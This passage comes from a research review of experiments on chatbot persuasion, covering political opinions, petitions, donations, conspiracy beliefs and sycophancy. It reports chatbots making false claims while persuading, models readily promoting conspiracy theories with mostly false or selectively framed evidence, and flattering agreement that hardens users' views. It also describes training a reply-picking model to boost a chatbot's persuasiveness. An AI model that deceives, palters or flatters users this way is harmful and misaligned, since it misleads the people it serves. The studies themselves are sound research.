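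Trust was also low before the current AI tools existed. In Schiff and colleagues' control groups, 28% and 33% of people said they trusted the media in early 2021, and 23% did in both November 2022 experiments. These figures are not a proper trend, because the groups had just learned about a political scandal and the researchers did not recruit them all in the same way. But if surveys had shown the same fall two years later, many people would have blamed ChatGPT.

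To isolate the effect of AI, researchers need to compare people who encounter AI fakes, or warnings about them, with similar people who don't. The German quiz included this comparison, and a single reminder caused a small, immediate loss of trust. That result doesn't show whether hundreds of reminders would cause a large loss or people would get used to them.

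## Experiments with persuasive chatbots: how far does one conversation move political views?

Unlike an article, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections and keep supplying arguments for as long as the conversation lasts. Several large experiments have measured how much one such conversation changes people's political views. The chatbot usually argues directly about the issue, so these experiments test open campaigning better than they test hidden steering in conversations about something else.

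### The standard experiment

A participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. A control group does the same but chats about something non-political.

> persuasive effect = average final rating after the persuasive chat − average final rating after the neutral chat

The control group matters because people rarely give the same answer twice. Suppose someone whose usual view is about 75 answers 85 the first time. Their second answer will probably be lower even if nobody argues with them. If the chatbot argues against their first answer, this drift will look like persuasion. The control group drifts too, so subtracting its average change removes the problem.

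One early study was Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite it as a sign that some chatbots could be at least as persuasive as ordinary people recruited online. Researchers have since tested much newer models against much better human persuaders.

### Voters in three elections

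Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. This is partly because supporters have less room to move, since someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only five points.

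David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was "on the order of a couple of percentage points" on a 0 to 100 scale. He called this "not a huge effect" but much bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. By autumn 2024 most Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, so the chatbots probably had less to add.

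The experiments measured stated preferences rather than votes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results apply to campaigns that disclose their chatbot's purpose. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts but still made false claims, and in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

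*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of chatbot persuasion, examined which features of a chatbot matter most. Its three experiments in Britain had 76,977 participants in total (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812) and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid.

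Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the effect was 52% larger. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interaction, but a three-point difference can easily go undetected in smaller studies. A conversation also contains far more argument than a 200-word message, so the gain may come from the extra argument rather than the back-and-forth.

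The researchers then compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, added to freely available models | 2.32 |
| The same software, added to leading companies' models | 0.63 |
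| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds. OpenAI doesn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

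Hackenburg and colleagues built the reply-picking software by training a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore do without a leading company's model, but would still need thousands of conversations with a record of how much each had changed someone's mind. The team that ran the 2026 study does not share most of its transcripts, partly because others could use them for this kind of training.

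The small gain from personal information agrees with most of the evidence on one-off targeted messages. In the fullest version, the model received the participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine other facts such as age and party. But every chatbot in the study could respond to what people said, so the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. They don't measure how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by responding to what each person says.

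#### Many claims in a short time

Chatbots told to provide facts were more persuasive than those told to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or draw out their experiences. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the number of factual claims explained the difference, so they used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

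Differences in the number of claims the chatbots made accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions in the study. This suggests that making more claims persuades people, but a chatbot that makes more claims may also write longer messages or sound more expert, and either could explain the result.

#### The cost to accuracy

A second model, which could search the web, rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, the cutoff for counting a claim as accurate.

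The changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5. Chatbots in these conditions made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The user would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, but also about three times as many accurate claims.

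The false claims don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. It's more likely that chatbots make false claims because they are pressed for more and more evidence on one side and run out of good evidence.

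If that is right, the trade-off is avoidable. Training open models to copy successful conversations made them 4.89 percentage points more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were. A campaign that checked its chatbot's claims might therefore lose little persuasive power. But it might also have little reason to check them, because people are poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

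### Against debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, even a highly skilled person should be less persuasive than a chatbot that writes much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The chatbots included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, participants discussed British policy questions. The table compares each group's effect with that of a neutral chat.

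| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and earned bonuses for being persuasive. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. Yet no human persuader had an estimated effect as high as the AI average.

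The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

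Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This experiment is better evidence than the earlier correlation that volume matters, because the researchers changed the volume themselves. They changed speed and length together, though, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Part of the AI's advantage may come from giving people less time to think of counterarguments. Even the heavily restricted chatbot was as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and a campaign would have no reason to restrict it.

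Some of the rules favoured the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from using AI text, but this also stopped those persuaders from pasting in answers they had prepared. Everyone communicated in writing with strangers, so the results don't show that a chatbot would beat a canvasser, who can be seen and heard, or a friend, whom the listener trusts.

### Against campaign advertisements

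Political advertisements are a more relevant comparison for chatbots than champion debaters, because far more voters encounter them. Lin and colleagues had to rely on older experiments with different people to compare their chatbots with advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried to compare the two directly. They tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 Americans in two experiments, in August and November 2025.

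One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. These numbers look larger than those from Britain partly because they measure the change in the share of people in favour, not movement along an opinion scale.

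The other issue was a $15 minimum wage, which the chatbots argued against in the first experiment. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues estimated the video's effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two samples. Their estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment had no human video. The claim that AI is more persuasive than campaign advertisements therefore rests on one direct comparison, about one policy, and one estimate.

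The comparison also doesn't account for how long the video and the conversation take. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation in that experiment had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The video may well have had more effect per minute of a voter's attention. Whether a campaign should prefer the chatbot depends on how hard it is to get people to talk to it for that long.

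Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok the least. In November, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of participants on the minimum wage, while Grok 4 moved 10.7%.

#### A disagreement about facts

Chen and colleagues also tested the instructions to provide facts that had worked so well in Britain. On average, the instructions did not make the models more persuasive. They seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect was 20.3 points with them and 17.4 without, but GPT-5's effect was only 11.0 points with them, compared with 20.4 without. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that chatbots persuaded less when forbidden to use facts. Chen and colleagues reply that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general.

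They also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relation to how far people's views moved. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relation. But a chatbot may suggest such an action because the person has already been persuaded, and the researchers caution against reading these results as cause and effect.

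The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were instead of counting claims, and a conversation can contain many factual claims without citing a source or statistic. The experiment that slowed the AI down is still good evidence that the volume of claims matters. The American results do undermine the idea that telling any model to use facts will make it more persuasive.

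### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort, so a change of opinion measured this way might not change behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

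Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive chat raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 in March 2026. The second experiment used some newer models, two new petitions and a new set of persuasive strategies, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more persuasive.

Of the eight strategies tested in the second experiment, providing facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Signatures increased by 23.7 points with a chatbot that could combine all the strategies, and by 21.2 points with one that helped people plan exactly when and how they would act.

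Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, either across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (0.05) or across the eight strategies of the second (0.18). These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few conditions. They are consistent with true correlations from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The reversal for factual information is more convincing, because the researchers planned the test in advance and the difference was clear.

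The explanation may be that the chatbots affected two groups differently. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who did. Getting supporters to act can help a campaign as much as converting opponents, but a study that measures only opinions would not detect it. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, so the results may not apply to more demanding actions.

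In a test with real money, the 2026 study of expert persuaders compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. It is easier to give away part of an unexpected pound than to give your own money, so the threefold advantage may not hold for larger sums.

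### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted the participants from their first three experiments again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the same issues, five to ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
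| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' was not. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the donation effect was no longer detectable in either group, compared with people who had had a neutral chat.

Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain a change that lasts for months, so at least some of the persuasion was real. But about 85% of the initial change had disappeared by the follow-up. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points at the follow-up.

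This decay matters less to a campaign that talks to voters in the last days before an election. But it weakens the argument that chatbots will gradually reshape what a society believes, unless people have many such conversations and the effects add up. These experiments can't show whether they would add up, because they tested how long the effect of a single conversation about an issue lasts, not the effect of a series.

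### Warning people first

A short warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the chat, some participants read a few sentences saying that language models can sound convincing while being wrong or one-sided, and that someone can instruct the models to persuade or manipulate. The chatbots then argued with participants about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics.

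People who read the warning changed their views about 48% less than people who did not (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change by 2.06 points. The average change without a warning was 8.42 points, so the reduction is closer to a quarter. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the change varied a lot between topics.

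The experiments also had no neutral chat. The chatbot argued against the participant's starting view unless that view was near the middle, so some of the 8.42 points are probably the ordinary drift described earlier, which no warning could prevent. If 2 points of an 8-point change were drift, a warning that removed 3 points would remove half of the 6 points of real persuasion, although it would appear to remove only three eighths. The comparison between people with and without the warning is still sound, because Orchinik and Rand assigned the warning at random.

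General trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. This is encouraging because some warnings about fakes also make people doubt true news. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people became better at telling the chatbot's good arguments from its bad ones or discounted everything it wrote.

A campaign or company trying to influence people secretly would not show them such a warning. Knowing about the attempt also does not fully protect people. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted.

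### Would anyone have the conversation?

All these experiments measure what happens once a person is talking to a persuasive chatbot, and their results largely agree. A single conversation with a recent model can change opinions on policy by several points or more, and changes them more than most of the human alternatives researchers have tried. Many of the studies share authors and recruit from the same survey company, Prolific, but Chen and colleagues, a separate team, also found large effects.

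The experiments can't show how many people would choose to have such a conversation. Researchers paid the participants, and in the 2026 study of expert persuaders the typical conversation about policy took 14 minutes. People in the 2025 study stayed for an average of seven turns when two would have earned the same fee, which is some evidence of interest. But they had already sat down to do a survey, while someone who gets a text message from a campaign's chatbot can just ignore it.

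If the people who reply are mainly supporters, the large effects on opponents seen in these experiments would rarely occur. But the petition results suggest that a chatbot could still help get supporters to act.

In a real campaign, a voter might also talk to both parties' chatbots, and the effects could partly cancel out. If a chatbot replaces a misleading advertisement, voters could end up better informed even if some of the chatbot's claims are false.

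A company that owns a popular chatbot already has an audience, but it would have to work its arguments into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field trial, suggests that this is much less effective than the open debates in these experiments.

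## Experiments on factual beliefs: chatbots that correct, mislead or agree with the user

Experiments on political opinions can show that a chatbot changed somebody's mind, but seldom whether the person is better informed, because most questions about policies and candidates have no agreed right answer. Other experiments study beliefs that are true or false, often conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for being very hard to correct.

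### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant named the theory and described the evidence for it in their own words. An AI model summarised this account in a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which responded to the evidence they had given. After the conversation, they rated the statement again. A control group instead talked to the chatbot about an unrelated topic.

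The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the conversations did not cover, also fell. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

The two-month result is surprising because most of the effect of persuasive chatbots on political opinions disappears within months. One possible reason for the difference is that people keep hearing both sides of a political issue, while someone who has learned what is wrong with a particular piece of evidence may never hear a defence of it.

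#### What does the work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans to find out why it works. The first of its two studies changed one feature of the conversation or the measurement at a time.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
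| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| Chatbot told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly mattered. Without evidence, the chatbot lost about two thirds of its effect, even though it still told people that the theory was false. It also told many more stories and appealed more to empathy, so this test compares evidence with stories and emotional appeals. The study was too small to rule out moderate effects of the other changes. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the chatbot's full effect.

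The second study used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The conversation therefore added little or nothing to the effect of a single tailored message. This fits the idea that AI is good at debunking because it can draw on information about almost any theory a person might name, while a human expert on the moon landings may have no answer to a claim about vaccines.

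Most participants remained believers but became less confident. In the second study, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, still on the "true" side of the scale. Of those who started on the "true" side, 23.1% ended on the "false" side after the conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

#### How large the effect is across trials

Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's *AI Trials Observatory* (2026) is a regularly updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites it as finding that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average across nine trials. That looks much smaller than the effects of 0.79 and 1.15 SD in the 2024 paper's two experiments.

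Some of the gap may come from the choice of SD. Only believers could take part in these experiments, so their first ratings were all in the upper half of the scale and had a small SD. For the standard conversation in *Just the Facts*, the SD of the ratings was 15.6 points beforehand and 24.6 afterwards. The 10.9-point fall is therefore 0.70 SD by the first measure and 0.44 by the second, which makes points on the scale a safer guide here.

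The method also works on conspiracy theories that are more political. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it before the 2024 US election on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The chatbot reduced their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated conversation did, and more than simply stating that the claims were wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked about as well as tailoring them to the facts they had cited. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report similar success with much older conspiracy theories.

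*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories soon after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Such theories should be harder for a chatbot to debunk than older ones, because there is little evidence to cite so soon after an event. People who had discussed theories about the first attempt on Trump were also less receptive to theories about the second, though the evidence for this effect is weaker.

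### Does it matter who people think is talking?

Later experiments suggest that debunking by chatbots doesn't work mainly because people think machines are neutral and defer to them. If it did, we could learn little from its success about the power of evidence to change minds. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

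When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, the conversations worked somewhat better on people who trusted AI more. But even people with low trust (one standard deviation below average) lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

A claim that a chatbot is politically biased reduces its persuasiveness more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT tried to correct one of these misconceptions in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the other party. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician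 from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was also lower, at 22.1% compared with 34.4% without a warning. Participants who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

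The true reduction may be larger than 28%, because some of the 1.20 points were probably ordinary drift, which no warning could prevent.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the debate and persuasion rows in the table above, where telling people about the chatbot's purpose made no clear difference. A 28% loss there would have been about 3 points, too small for that study to detect reliably. Being told that a chatbot is meant to change your mind is also milder than being told that it is biased towards your opponents.

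The result complicates the case for warning people about AI. Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning made people harder to persuade, which is useful when a chatbot is arguing one side of a political question. But in this experiment the chatbot was told to be truthful, and the warning helped people keep beliefs that mainstream economists consider wrong. A politician who calls chatbots biased could therefore make supporters less likely to give up mistaken beliefs, without making any false claims about the economy.

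### Talking people into conspiracy theories

If debunking works by supplying a lot of relevant evidence, a chatbot might also promote false beliefs by supplying invented or misleading evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Using undecided people made the comparison fair, because neither side had to argue with an audience of firm believers or sceptics. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

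The table shows the average change in belief on the 0 to 100 scale and how many of the chatbot's checkable claims were clearly false when it argued for the theory. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to lie in every row except the third.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
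| GPT-4o with its normal safeguards | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the chatbot was about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. GPT-4o's normal safeguards made no significant difference, and it promoted a theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. No group chatted about an unrelated topic, but this probably matters little, because beliefs barely changed in the control groups of similar experiments and people who start near the middle of a scale have no obvious tendency to drift in one direction.

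The average shifts in belief were similar, but large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to convince many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

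#### The effect of having to tell the truth

Telling the chatbot to use only accurate claims cut the promoting effect by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory once it began listing facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the ordinary version's.

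This seems to clash with the earlier finding that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive about British policy. The likely reason is that most policy questions have plenty of true evidence on both sides, so a chatbot can persuade without false claims, while there is less true evidence for a false conspiracy theory. Even here, a higher rate of false claims did not always go with more persuasion. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief more. That comparison is weak evidence, though, because the two models differ in many other ways.

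Accuracy doesn't fully protect users either. The truthful version still raised belief by 4.6 points, mostly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. Researchers call this paltering, and the accurate story about a doctor's death misled people on Facebook in 2021 in the same way. Fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time would find little to correct.

When instructed to argue for the theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4% of conversations and mostly argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people in these conversations. A capable chatbot therefore does not have to follow such instructions, but three of the four leading models in that experiment did.

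#### Correcting the damage

When a chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants after the final rating that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

New false beliefs are therefore not especially hard to correct. But few people deceived outside an experiment would get an immediate confession and a point-by-point rebuttal, and the confession alone may have caused much of the correction. The experiments also can't show how long an uncorrected belief would have lasted, because leaving participants misinformed would have been unethical. The effect of debunking a theory lasts for two months, but nobody knows whether the effect of promoting one would last that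 long.

#### Public posts

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in which Claude and Grok promoted the theory raised it by 8.8 and 8.5 points respectively, but neither rise was statistically significant. People may entertain a strange idea privately but not want to endorse it publicly. If so, a chatbot that misleads its users would do less damage to what other people read than the changes in belief suggest. However, the experiment measured only whether people said they would share a post.

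Costello and colleagues conclude that people are naturally no better at resisting a misleading chatbot than an accurate one. The evidence supports this well for undecided people and for average changes in belief. But the conclusion is too strong for AI in general, because developers can make a model much better at correcting than at misleading, as the results with the accuracy instruction and GPT-5.2 both show. It is still worrying that whoever writes the instructions can often choose whether a chatbot corrects or misleads, and that the people talking to it would have difficulty noticing. Participants rated the chatbot that argued *for* the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

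### Chatbots that are just answering a question

Most people who ask a chatbot for facts are using one that has not been instructed to change their minds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain on political issues including immigration. Participants rated their belief in various claims, then researched the issues using a chatbot or web search. Using a chatbot increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones about as much as web search did, whichever model and instructions the researchers used.

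In these trials, then, people's usual sources would not have informed them better. But the trials covered prominent issues that many reliable sources discuss, so the results may not hold for obscure questions or local news.

A chatbot can also give correct answers on its own but fail to help its users do the same. According to AIhub, a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that chatbots working alone got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots got it less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. The chatbots did no harm by that measure, but testing them alone would have greatly exaggerated how much they helped.

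Experiments in which the AI is wrong show a clearer danger. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments that gave 3,132 people difficult questions, designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and always let them decline to answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to this advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%.

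The fall in accuracy was expected, since the researchers made sure that following the AI led to a wrong answer. It is more informative that many people who would have recognised that they didn't know the answer gave one anyway. Participants' confidence also nearly doubled. This happened even when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people rely on the AI less and admit ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Whether relying on AI in this way does more harm than good depends on how often a real chatbot would be wrong, which the experiments don't show.

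Chatbots' errors can also reduce belief in true information. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Users like agreement, so a company that trains its chatbot on their approval may make it sycophantic without intending to.

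Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Brief conversations with chatbots that agreed made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while conversations with chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and thought them less biased.

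Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels between people, including some from participants' own lives. People who got flattering responses from a chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again, so users are unlikely to complain about the flattery.

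These experiments provide only indirect evidence that sycophancy strengthens *false* beliefs, because they concern political opinions and quarrels, which rarely have checkable answers. The conspiracy experiments provide more direct evidence, because a chatbot that argued for the theory raised belief in claims that were mostly false. But those participants were undecided, and their chatbot was instructed to build a case, which goes well beyond agreeing. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts explained the gain in certainty, whereas validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. If that is right, praise such as "what a great question" does little harm by itself, and the danger comes from chatbots that look for evidence that the user is right.

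A better test would use questions whose answers researchers can check later. Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization* describes such a design, with 1,000 Americans. Participants first told an AI interviewer what they thought of Donald Trump's economic and trade policies, then predicted, for a reward, whether his approval ratings on those subjects would rise or fall. One group had no AI help, a second could consult an assistant that had access to their interview, and a third could consult one that didn't. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether an assistant that knows its user's opinions gives different predictions and leaves the user more confident. Comparing either with the first group shows whether people would have predicted better without AI.

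The experiments by Rathje and Cheng and their colleagues tested reactions to short exchanges, but the most serious fear about sycophancy is that people will return to the same chatbot for weeks while a mistaken belief grows. They may be rare and unusually vulnerable, in which case an experiment on a few thousand ordinary volunteers could easily miss them. For now, the evidence about them comes from records of real conversations.

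## Field experiments: what happens outside the survey

Field experiments test persuasion in settings where people, unlike survey participants, can easily ignore the message. Political scientists ran many of them on election campaigns before chatbots existed, and usually found much smaller effects than surveys had suggested.

### Campaigns before chatbots

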